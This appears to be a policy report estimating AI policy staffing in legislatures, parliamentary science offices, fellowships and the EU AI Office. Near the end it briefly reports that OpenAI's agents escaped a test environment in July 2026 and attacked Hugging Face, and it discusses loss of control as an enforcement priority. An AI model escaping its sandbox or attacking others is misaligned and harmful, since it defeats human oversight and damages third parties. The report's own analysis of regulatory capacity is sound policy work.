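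The legislative branch receives only about 0.4% of the money Congress allocates each year, but voters dislike spending on Congress, and members are careful not to appear to be helping themselves. The House bill for 2027 would freeze members' pay, and the one amendment to remove the freeze was withdrawn before a vote. A member who asks for more AI staff has to justify a visible cost now for better laws that voters may never notice. Members don't have to defend that spending if they take on a privately funded fellow instead.

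### State legislatures

State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 with fewer staff to help them. If drafting and analysing each bill took one person an average of two weeks, the work would require about 65 full-time staff for a year across 45 states. A state could therefore handle many AI bills in a year without employing a full-time AI specialist.

California has one of the best-staffed legislatures. Lawyers in its Office of Legislative Counsel draft bills for members, and committee consultants analyse them. Outside experts also clearly influenced its law on frontier AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's first bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener drew on their 2025 report for a narrower bill that emphasised transparency, which Newsom signed that September. The experts gave both sides a basis for agreement, though the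 narrower scope probably mattered as much as their advice. The California Council on Science and Technology also runs the state's own placement fellowship, which sends scientists to work in the legislature for a year, but it covers all of science, so a fellow may spend the year on water or wildfires rather than AI.

In New York, much of the expertise behind the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, came from its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and used to work in the technology industry. He didn't have to rely on an aide or a lobbyist to explain the technology, and a state-employed drafting commission could turn his ideas into legal text. This helped with one bill, but few legislatures have a member with his background, and New York's will lose his expertise when he leaves.

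The Texas legislature meets in regular session for only 140 days every two years. The Texas Legislative Council, a permanent agency, drafts bills for members. In 2023 the state created an advisory council of officials, legislators and outside experts to study how its agencies used AI. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, one of the state's leading AI legislators, co-chaired the advisory council, which gave him a reason to study the technology between sessions. He then wrote the broader AI law that Texas passed in 2025.

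Legislators also share expertise across state lines. The Future of Privacy Forum has convened a bipartisan working group, led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, where members from dozens of states compare drafts and hear from specialists. A small legislature can learn from another state's mistakes while spending almost nothing. But the group also gives its organisers influence over many bills, which is partly why Ted Cruz questioned the forum's work with state legislators. Members still need their own staff to adapt borrowed drafts to their state's law and tell them when a draft won't work.

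## AI expertise in parliaments outside the United States

In Britain and Germany, government ministries write most of the bills that parliament considers. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament amends them and negotiates the result with national governments. Civil servants therefore do much of the policy development that falls to congressional staff in Washington, as Transformer points out. A British MP needs an aide who can find the weak points in a ministry's bill, suggest questions for the minister, or plan an inquiry, and rarely needs one who can turn a general idea into a long bill.

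Scrutinising legislation takes fewer people than drafting it, but ministries usually know more about AI than the parliaments that scrutinise them. The British government has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits to attract specialists, while Parliament's science office has 13 permanent staff to cover all of science.

### The United Kingdom

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has advised both Houses of the UK Parliament since 1989. Its head, Bennett (2026), writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that it has 13 staff, including eight who work on research and three who work on links with academics. He gives no figure for 2022, so his account doesn't show whether the office has grown since then.

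POST also relies on people it does not pay itself. Each year, about 30 PhD students funded by outside research bodies spend 13 weeks there, together adding about 7.5 FTEs. Eight academics, called Thematic Research Leads, spend three days a week in Parliament and the rest at their universities. They add 4.8 FTEs, bringing POST's total to about 25.

One of POST's eight research leads covers AI. In February 2025, *Are you making the most of POST* (2025), published on w4mp, a website for MPs' staff, listed six recent POST publications, two of them about AI in mental healthcare. If AI makes up between one-eighth and one-third of POST's work, it occupies roughly three to eight people. This range is uncertain because both samples are tiny and the two briefings are as much about healthcare as about AI. POST was also working on such subjects before ChatGPT. Its board approved a briefing on AI and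 healthcare in 2020, according to Bournemouth University (2020).

Members, their staff and parliamentary teams can propose topics for POST briefings. POST checks that no other research team in Parliament is covering the same topic, then takes its shortlist to a board of parliamentarians and outside experts. A PhD fellow usually does most of the research, supervised by a permanent member of staff. The fellow spends the first three weeks reading and settling the scope, interviews up to 15 people, and finishes a draft with the supervisor by week eight. Outside reviewers see the draft by week ten. The briefing has at most 3,600 words, plus a summary, and makes no recommendations.

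The reviewers include the government department responsible for the subject, which may comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus. Its review probably catches mistakes, but it also gives the department an early look at material that MPs may use against it.

An MP who needs help with an amendment this week can't wait three to six months, so she would go to the House of Commons Library, which answers thousands of confidential questions a year. POST generally answers questions only about its recent publications, because its team is too small to stay expert in everything.

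Its main users are select committees, the cross-party groups that examine government departments and publish reports to which the government must respond. Committees employ specialists who plan inquiries, find witnesses and help write the reports. How much time a specialist spends on AI depends on which inquiries the committee's members choose. Committee teams ask POST to help scope inquiries, and some PhD fellows work for a committee directly. Bennett gives the example of the Commons science committee's inquiry into AI governance.

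Across all subjects, 54 debates, committee reports and Library briefings cited POST's research between January and July 2025. Three members cited it in one debate on generative AI in schools, and a Lords committee cited it in a report on AI and creative technology companies. A review summarised by Bennett found that legislators use research to make decisions, to think about an issue, or to support a position for strategic reasons. Citation counts don't distinguish between these uses. The three citations in the schools debate are good evidence that members or their staff read POST's briefings, but weak evidence that any of them changed their mind.

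### Germany

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) since 1990. The current contract lasts until 2028, according to KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023). The Bundestag's research committee directs TAB's work through a small group with one member from each party group. The members meet about once a month, work by consensus, and prepare every decision, from the choice of topics to the acceptance of final reports.

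On 10 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, the committee asked for a study of the chatbot, with special attention to schools, universities and vocational training. TAB could start quickly because it was already monitoring AI in education (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023). The committee published the study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023), ten weeks later, on 21 April.

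Albrecht's study described how language models had developed and what they could and couldn't do, then examined possible uses in business, health, public communication and law. TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) lists misuse, discrimination and less trustworthy information among the risks it identified. The study set out questions for policymakers but did not propose a law.

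Five days after the study was published, the committee discussed it publicly with outside experts. At least two of them, Klüwer (2023), in *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, and Rothe, in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, listed the German AI industry's association as an affiliation. Members who had read the study could check these experts' claims against a source that had no products to sell. The digital affairs committee held its own hearing on generative AI on 24 May, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023).

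The study was TAB's most popular publication of 2023, with 8,862 downloads, compared with 5,020 for a report on power cuts. Many of those readers were probably teachers, students and journalists, so the hearing is better evidence that parliament used the study. According to TAB's annual report, the study encouraged a new series of short studies on urgent topics. An effect on legislation would be hard to find, partly because the main law on AI was being negotiated in Brussels rather than Berlin.

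TAB has continued to work on AI, mostly on its uses in particular fields:

| Subject | Type of work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and similar models | Background paper | Published April 2023 |
| Deepfakes | Short study | Presented to the committee December 2025 |
| AI in education | Full study | Due in 2026 |
| AI in local power grids | Full study | Commissioned 2024–25 |
| AI, biotechnology and biological weapons | Full study | Commissioned 2024–25 |
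| AI in football, the creative industries and rare cancers; AI agents | Four profiles of about ten pages each | Published 2024–25 |

Only the study of biological weapons clearly deals with catastrophic risk. AI remains a minor part of TAB's output. Of the 14 studies it completed in 2024 and 2025, only the one on deepfakes was mainly about AI, although another examined the use of data analysis to manage public employees. AI was the subject of four of its 18 short profiles.

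These counts substitute for staff numbers because the activity report, TAB (2026), gives no staff total. It names two recruits: an economist who covers energy, mobility and digitalisation, and a data scientist who helps TAB test AI tools for its own research. Neither works only on AI policy, and the deputy head retired as they arrived, so the report shows a net gain of at most one person.

TAB's work also depends on the parliamentary calendar. By July 2024, members had chosen 12 topics to fill its schedule into 2026. An early election then interrupted their work, and the monthly meetings did not resume until September 2025. Because TAB plans so far ahead, it needs its short studies to keep up with AI.

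### Austria, without an office of its own

The Austrian parliament has no equivalent of TAB, and its members turned to the government to learn about ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Nationalrat, Austria's lower house, debated a motion asking the finance and social affairs ministries to commission a study of where Austrians were already using such AI and how it might affect consumers (Nationalrat 2023). The motion had broad support in committee.

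A ministry that commissions a study can usually choose the researchers and define the questions. This control matters little for a first look at shopping habits, but it would be a serious weakness if parliament wanted to examine the ministry's own AI plans.

The parliament does get regular outside advice from the Austrian Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute, which monitors new technologies for it together with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. In May 2023 the two institutes produced a six-page paper on generative AI, ÖAW-ITA's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), which they updated in November 2024. ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025) raised the questions of who is liable when an AI agent books the wrong holiday and how to protect the sensitive data it handles. The latest report in the series, Fischer, Frey and colleagues' *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026),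 was published in May 2026.

This arrangement gives a small parliament competent summaries without a permanent office, and lets two countries share researchers. Unlike the arrangement in Berlin, it doesn't give members a standing group that meets its advisers every month. More than 20 advisory bodies also exchange work through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which devoted its annual conferences to generative AI in 2023 and to AI and democracy in 2024.

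### The European Parliament

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the text barely touched on general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament was still preparing its amendments when ChatGPT appeared, so its negotiators had to work out a position on these models within months.

In the European Parliament, much of the detailed work on any EU law is done by political groups' advisers, who each follow a particular committee, and by members' own assistants. They go through the amendments line by line and leave the most disputed points for the members to settle. Most handle several laws at once. If, for illustration, each of the seven political groups at the time had two advisers and two assistants who spent half their time on the AI Act, that would be 28 people but only 14 full-time equivalents, and most of them would have moved on to other laws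 once it passed.

The European Parliamentary Research Service provides background material to members and committees. It says it produces nearly 1,000 publications a year and analyses every substantial legislative proposal at each stage. The service covers all EU policy, and its work on AI has continued since the AI Act passed. In July 2026, *The debate on AI and jobs* (Pape, 2026) briefed members on which jobs AI might automate and which it might only change.

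The Parliament also has a science and technology panel, STOA, which commissions studies of new technologies. Its 27 members, four of whom chair it, are elected politicians (European Science-Media Hub, *European Parliament's Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders*, 2024), not AI policy staff. The panel was interested in AI before 2019, according to STOA's *AI-related activities*, so it had material to offer when the AI Act came before Parliament. European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence* (2024) credits the panel with "feeding the discussions" on the act. This is plausible, but the Parliament runs the Hub, and a study that members discussed did not necessarily change the text. Matching STOA's recommendations to particular amendments would be a better test of its influence.

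Since the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, members of the European Parliament have had to check whether the Commission can enforce it. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, the Polish member Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to apply its rules. The reply gave staff totals for the Commission's AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Submitting a written question takes little work for a member's office, provided that someone there knows what to ask.

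### European fellowships

The Talos Fellowship, formerly the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, is the nearest European counterpart to Horizon. Fellows spend eight weeks in an online reading group and a week in Brussels meeting people who work on AI policy. Some then take a paid placement of four to six months. In 2024 the stipend was €2,000 a month, according to *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*.

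About 50 people a year now take part in Talos Network's program. *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an earlier funding appeal by Conrad, reported 66 graduates and 17 think-tank placements. By late 2025, according to Talos Network, 58 of 83 alumni (70%) had moved into jobs that contributed directly to AI policy or safety. The organization also mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people. If all of them were counted, the share would fall below 60%, though some may have finished too recently to have found a job.

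Talos alumni work at the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, at think tanks such as RAND Europe and the Centre for European Policy Studies, and in national parliaments. Talos doesn't say how many went to each. It reports that a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations ranked it second worldwide as a source of policy recruits. This suggests that employers in that field value its fellows, but it is little evidence of how parliaments regard them.

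A six-month junior placement costs Talos €20,000, equivalent to €40,000 a year, well below the $78,000 base pay of a junior Horizon fellow. Talos's 2026 budget of €2.5 million comes to about €50,000 for each of 50 fellows, but also covers a new programme for people with at least ten years' experience. Talos hopes to have trained more than 400 people by 2030, but at 50 a year it would reach about 330.

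Most of the money has come from Coefficient Giving through Good Ventures, the same donors who support Horizon. In Washington, this funding has caused controversy but has not kept fellows out of Congress. Talos says European government institutions can be reluctant or unable to accept staff funded by a single American donor. It names think tanks, advocacy groups and the OECD's AI policy body as hosts, but no parliament. In *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, the Centre for Future Generations, one of the hosts, describes a placement that Talos funds.

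Talos was therefore trying to raise €200,000 from other donors, enough to place ten junior fellows in government. It is not sure that these placements would achieve more than ones at think tanks. One reader of its appeal questioned whether a Talos fellow does more to reduce the risks of AI than the person an employer would otherwise have hired.

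## Staffing the EU AI Office

Piotr Müller put his question to the European Commission, the EU's executive, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, not the Parliament. The Commission set up the Office in 2024 inside DG CONNECT, its digital policy department. Members of the European Parliament can question the Office's work and vote on the EU budget that pays for it, but they don't choose its staff or its cases. Unlike legislative aides or think-tank researchers, the Office's staff can require an AI company to hand over information, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

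### Powers and units

Several authorities enforce the AI Act, which covers both AI models and the products built on them. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The office also supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those that EU institutions use.

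Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from such models. The Commission has singled out four, according to the Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk, because a model that misled millions of voters could pose a systemic risk without threatening mass death.

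Two of the Office's six units enforce most of these rules. A2 handles regulation and compliance, and A3, the AI safety unit, checks how developers of the most advanced models manage systemic risks. An investigation can involve both units because the Office puts technical, legal and policy staff on the same case team, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Other staff at the Office work on subjects such as international coordination and socially useful AI.

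Cases usually begin with informal contact. Matthieu Delescluse, the head of A3, said in early 2026 that his unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models. If talks fail, the Office can send a formal request for information. It can then demand access to the model to evaluate it, order the provider to reduce a risk, and finally restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. A provider that withholds information, refuses access or ignores an order faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

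The Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Staff in A2 or A3 have to read every answer and assess whether it is credible.

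### How many people are in post

Early plans in February 2024 were for about 100 staff. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140. Most of them had not yet arrived, though some later accounts treat the figure as the number already working there. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted around 85 staff that December, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had worked on the Act for his political group.

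The Office had grown to more than 125 people by September 2025 and wanted another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported that in November it planned to add 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Müller in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff. In August a Commission official put the number at about 145, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

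For A3 alone, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a figure slightly below Virkkunen's.

| Date | Number | Whom it covers | Planned or in post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 | Whole Office | Planned | Early plans |
| May 2024 | over 140 | Whole Office | Planned | Commission announcement |
| December 2024 | about 85 | Whole Office | In post | Voss |
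| December 2024 | about 30 | Staff working on the AI Act | In post | Voss |
| September 2025 | over 125 | Whole Office | In post | Transformer |
| September 2025 | 35 more | Whole Office | Planned for end of 2025 | Transformer |
| November 2025 | 53 more | Central enforcement and a test scheme for companies | Planned | Bertuzzi |
| 2026, before August | over 140 | Whole Office | In post | Agence Europe |
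| 2026, before August | over 40 | A3 | In post | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 36 or 37 | A3 | In post | Stan; tportal |
| July 2026 | 71 | A2 and A3 together | In post | Politis |
| August 2026 | about 145 | Whole Office | In post | Dagens PS |
| 2027 | about 40 more | Mainly A2 and A3 | Planned, if the budget allows | European Commission |

The Office grew by about 40 people in the nine months to September 2025, but by only about 20 in the following 11 months. Meeting its 2025 target would have brought it to about 160 staff by that December, but it was still about 15 short the next August. Adding up the planned posts in the table could count some twice, because the 53 from November 2025 may include some of the 35 announced earlier or some of the 40 advertised for 2027.

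Enforcement staff have grown faster than the Office as a whole. If Voss's 30 people were roughly the staff of A2 and A3, those units more than doubled in 20 months. They now make up about half the Office. Some of the other half may run programmes to promote AI rather than make policy, so the Office contributes at most 145 people to the AI policy workforce. The 71 people in A2 and A3 are a cautious minimum.

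The figures for A3 differ by only about five people. Virkkunen said "over 40", while journalists gave 36 or 37 a few weeks before or after the new powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times again put the unit at about 40 in late September. Staff may have joined or left between these dates, or Virkkunen may have included trainees or national experts on loan while the Commission's press officers left them out. The combined total of 71 doesn't settle the matter, since A3 could have 36 people and A2 35, or A3 41 and A2 30. A range of 36 to just over 40 is accurate enough for estimating how many people work on catastrophic risk.

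McNeil (2026) reported the same week, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people", which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If these were new staff added to the 140 already in post, the Office would have had almost 180 staff in August, well above the official's figure of 145. The 38 were more likely the existing members of A3, who were about to receive new powers, or a different count of the 40 posts planned for 2027.

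### From application to contract

The Office hires many of its specialists as contract agents, who work for the Commission for a limited time, unlike its permanent officials. Under the Commission's 2026 call for applicants, candidates register with EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post becomes vacant, staff search the forms for the best matches and may ask those candidates to take a computer-based multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both. Passing the test does not guarantee a job.

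The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six. This limit creates a constant need for new recruits. A unit of 40 people on such contracts would have to replace nearly seven of them every year, even if nobody left early:

40 staff ÷ 6 years ≈ 7 replacements a year

The people who leave would include some who had spent years learning how particular companies test their models.

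Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay very little tax. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Transformer that this would be good pay in almost any other sector in Europe, but that it doesn't compete with what AI experts can earn. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can receive more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave the Commission little room to offer more to candidates it badly wants.

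Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. This rules out most researchers in the United States and Britain, where much of the relevant experience is. The office also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and described it as "an implicit political desire". It can still slow hiring when several of the best candidates for a small team come from the same country.

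Few Europeans are suitable for the jobs. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface said that those who are in demand often move to the United States, or to European centres of AI such as London and Paris. Few of them already live in Brussels. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. His institute wants strict enforcement of the Act and helps fund Transformer's publisher, but other people in the same article describe the same obstacles.

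The Office has nevertheless recruited some well-qualified people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Jan Brauner, A3's first staff member, had worked at Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some experts appear willing to accept lower pay to enforce the first law of its kind.

Keeping staff may be harder. At least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer. Wout Schellaert, who had evaluated models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission at the start of 2025 and had left by August 2026. Departure figures for the Office do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether these cases are typical. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, has called for secure contracts and competitive pay. The Centre for Future Generations'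 *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends that governments pay AI experts nearly as much as the industry does.

### The vacancy at the top of A3

A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, filled in. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, the Centre for Future Generations criticized the Office for going more than 100 days without a head of A3 or a lead scientific adviser. It pointed out that CAISI had hired Paul Christiano in about the same amount of time.

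In January 2026 the Commission chose Delescluse, a career official who had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, so he was not the kind of candidate the Centre for Future Generations had wanted. There is still a reasonable case for him, because a regulator that may have to defend a fine against a very large company needs someone who knows the Commission's procedures, and Möller and others can supply the technical knowledge. But his appointment may make it harder to recruit leading researchers, who often want to work for someone whose research they respect, and the unit can't compete on pay.

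Unit A3 had no permanent head when it carried out its most important early task, issuing a code of practice in the summer of 2025 that tells developers how they can meet their obligations. By mid-September, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though Meta refused. While the unit was choosing its first staff, the person running it was also responsible for five other units.

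The Office took even longer to find a chief scientific adviser, who was supposed to guide its evaluations of models. Applications closed in December 2024, but news reports named Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, to the role only in the summer of 2026. The Office had no chief scientific adviser for most of its first two years.

### The call for 40 more staff

The Commission's latest call closed on 8 September 2026. It offered about 40 contract posts over the course of 2027, mainly in A2 and A3, for four kinds of applicant:

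| Profile | Main work |
|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Evaluate models, develop tests, investigate possible breaches |
| Legal officer | Interpret the Act, draft guidelines, work on cases |
| Operations specialist | Track contact with companies, prepare briefings, manage projects |
| Paralegal | Research, draft and manage case files |

The technical profile covers specialists in loss of control, biological weapons, and cyberattacks, as well as auditors, economists, and social scientists who study AI's effects on society. Legal officers need a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. Former regulators can apply, as can people who have advised companies on EU rules, whose experience should help the Office anticipate how companies will defend themselves. The posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

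The Commission did not say how it would divide the posts between profiles or units. If it filled all 40 and nobody left, A2 and A3 would grow from 71 people to 111, or by 56%. An equal split between the two units would bring A3 to between 55 and 60. Some of the new staff would be paralegals and project managers, so the number of people able to test a model would grow by less than these totals suggest. Support staff are still valuable because they can handle tasks such as chasing late replies from companies, which gives experts in fields such as biological weapons more time for evaluations.

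These jobs depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its longer-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. It does not appear to have published how many people applied or whether it has made any offers. The posts are for 2027, so the call would not have failed if no one had been hired by late 2026. The combined size of A2 and A3 at the end of 2027 will be a better test.

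### Help from outside

The Commission has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They also advise on how to classify models under the law, since a company's duties depend on the classification.

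The panel gives the Office access to people it could never hire full-time. If each of the 60 members gave one working day a month, together they would provide a little over three full-time equivalents. They can tell A3 whether a proposed test is any good, but they are unlikely to have time to run it on every new model and write up the results.

A separate Advisory Forum of companies, academics and civil society groups covers the whole Act, including technical standards. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to the Mythos model. The Office also has channels for complaints from the public and tips from whistleblowers at AI companies. These may reveal problems that staff would have missed, though someone must still investigate each one.

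### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, whose main subject is close to A3's, had about 250 employees in August 2025, at least six times as many as A3. Around 90 of them were technical, two to four times as many as in A3. Virkkunen said that most of A3's members had technical backgrounds, which puts their number above 20.

Several advantages besides its exemption from civil service pay limits helped the institute grow. It accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with about $55 million for the AI Office, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its founders deliberately kept it clear of much of the government's bureaucracy. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that Britain's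 latest Budget includes another £120 million for the institute, but doesn't give the number of years this will cover.

These advantages arrived together, so it is difficult to tell which mattered most. The staff who moved from Brussels to the institute had already met the EU's citizenship requirement and passed its selection process, which suggests that something else attracted them to London, perhaps pay, colleagues or more interesting research. Grosse-Holz moved from the institute to Brussels.

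The institute's researchers can also spend their time on research, because Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and the institute doesn't impose fines or prepare legal cases. The AI Office has more than 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer, and must be able to defend its decisions in court. Copying the institute's hiring rules would probably help the Office find technical experts faster, but the Office would still need lawyers and investigators, which the institute does not.

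### How many staff enforcement needs

Voss argued in December 2024 that A2 and A3 should have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. He took the number from the Commission's staffing promise for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The comparison is politically effective, but it doesn't show that the AI Act takes the same amount of work to enforce. The units had barely a third of that number in July 2026, and filling all 40 posts planned for 2027 would bring them to just over half.

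Dagens PS, citing the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, reported that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models and suggested that the job would probably take more than 150. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published on a Czech technology site, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030.

The letter's target of 160 staff is much more likely to cover only the people supervising the most advanced models than the whole Office. The whole Office already had about 145 staff, so a target of 160 for all of it would mean just 15 more people in four years. AI Founders also compares the 160 with the 36 people in post when enforcement began, and discusses what would happen if that team reached half the target. On this reading, the target is more than four times A3's present size. The Czech summary is not fully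 reliable, however, since it describes the 36 as regulating AI across the entire EU, although national authorities are responsible for most AI products.

On the narrower reading, A3 would need about 124 more people by the end of 2030, or nearly 30 a year on top of replacements for those who leave. The entire AI Office grew by only about 20 people in the year before August 2026. More money alone would probably not produce that growth while candidates wait months for an answer and contracts end after six years.

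The best argument for a larger A3 is that the EU needs to check companies' claims. In November 2026 the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI risk, wrote to EU leaders with support from two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they pointed out that the strictest rules depend largely on what developers report about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company had used and whether its evaluation results were accurate. A lawyer can see that a safety report is missing a section, but finding wrong results takes someone who can run the tests.

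More staff would not solve every problem. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the Commission's powers were uncertain because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The New York Times called this a murky area, according to Uuk. A unit of 160 would face the same legal question as a unit of 36. Enforcement is also politically difficult, since the Trump administration has objected strongly when EU rules have hurt American technology companies.

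Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face have also led to a dispute about what the existing staff should work on. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the Commission must not put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She told Dagens PS that headlines should not set its priorities, because the Act covers a much wider range of risks. An escape by an AI agent attracts more attention than a model that treats people unfairly or a company that conceals its training data, but those problems may already be affecting many people.

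Supporters of a larger A3 can reply that a failure of control could do irreversible damage, and that few national authorities could examine the most advanced models themselves. Complaints about individual products can often go to a regulator in a member state, but there is no similar fallback if A3 misses a dangerous capability in a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

Staff numbers and early cases don't suggest that the Commission has gone as far as Lázaro Cabrera feared. A2 has almost as many people as A3, or perhaps three-quarters as many if Virkkunen's figure is right. The first formal requests covered training data and copyright as well as safety, and the set on training data went to more than 30 companies. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic came later, in the autumn, and will have taken up more of the same people's time.

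The two sides conflict most if the number of posts stays fixed, since any specialist the Office hires to work on loss of control then takes a post that could have gone to a lawyer for discrimination cases. With 40 new posts, the Commission could strengthen A3 without shrinking A2, and a published breakdown of those posts would show which risks it had prioritised. Lázaro Cabrera will be well placed to ask for that breakdown, because on 16 November the Advisory Forum elected her as one of its two chairs, to speak for its non-commercial members for the next two years.

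## How much of the workforce works on catastrophic risk

No employer in AI policy seems to publish a breakdown of how many of its staff work on catastrophic risk, so estimates rest on job titles, publications and informed guesses. Lázaro Cabrera could ask for such a breakdown, but it would cover 40 posts in one office. The most complete guess is Stephen McAleese's list from September 2025, which has about 500 people worldwide in non-technical AI safety. Some of them work on other subjects, and the list misses many people who belong on it. It also leaves out most of the wider AI policy workforce, so it can't be used alone to calculate the share who work on catastrophic risk.

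### How to calculate the share

The calculation starts with a list, without duplicates, of all the AI policy posts at the employers in question. Each post is focused, partial or unrelated to catastrophic risk. A focused post counts in full. A partial post counts only for the fraction of its time that goes to catastrophic risk, which is its weight:

share = (focused posts + weight × partial posts) ÷ all AI policy posts

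Suppose a think tank has 20 AI policy posts: six focused on catastrophic risk, eight partly on it and six on other subjects. With a weight of 0.25, the eight partial posts count as two, so the share of the workforce on catastrophic risk is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. The weight is a guess, because hardly anyone records working hours by type of risk, so it makes sense to test a range. A weight of 0.1 gives 34% and a weight of 0.5 gives 50%.

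The weight given to mixed posts matters most where few posts focus on catastrophic risk. If every aide in a legislature who handles AI divides her time among deepfakes, chatbots and frontier models, no post is focused and the share equals the weight. Where most posts are focused, a bad guess about the weight has little effect on the share.

### McAleese's 2025 list

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) updates McAleese's estimate of about 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022. Its text gives 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical organisations, plus about 600 in technical research, but its table lists only 45 non-technical organisations, with 489 FTEs. McAleese probably revised the text without updating the table, in which case the four missing organisations have about 11 FTEs in total. The 489 figure is more useful here because readers can check every entry in the table.

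Seven organisations account for 200 of the 489 people. The European AI Office has 50, GovAI 40, and the UK AI Security Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge 25 each. CSET, the forecasting group Epoch AI and the campaign group Pause AI have 20 each. The other 38 organisations average fewer than eight people.

McAleese found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. If an organisation also worked on other subjects, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety. He called each final figure "an intuitive guess". He gave a range of 41 to 203 for his 2022 total but no range for his 2025 total, which makes the 2025 total look more precise than it is.

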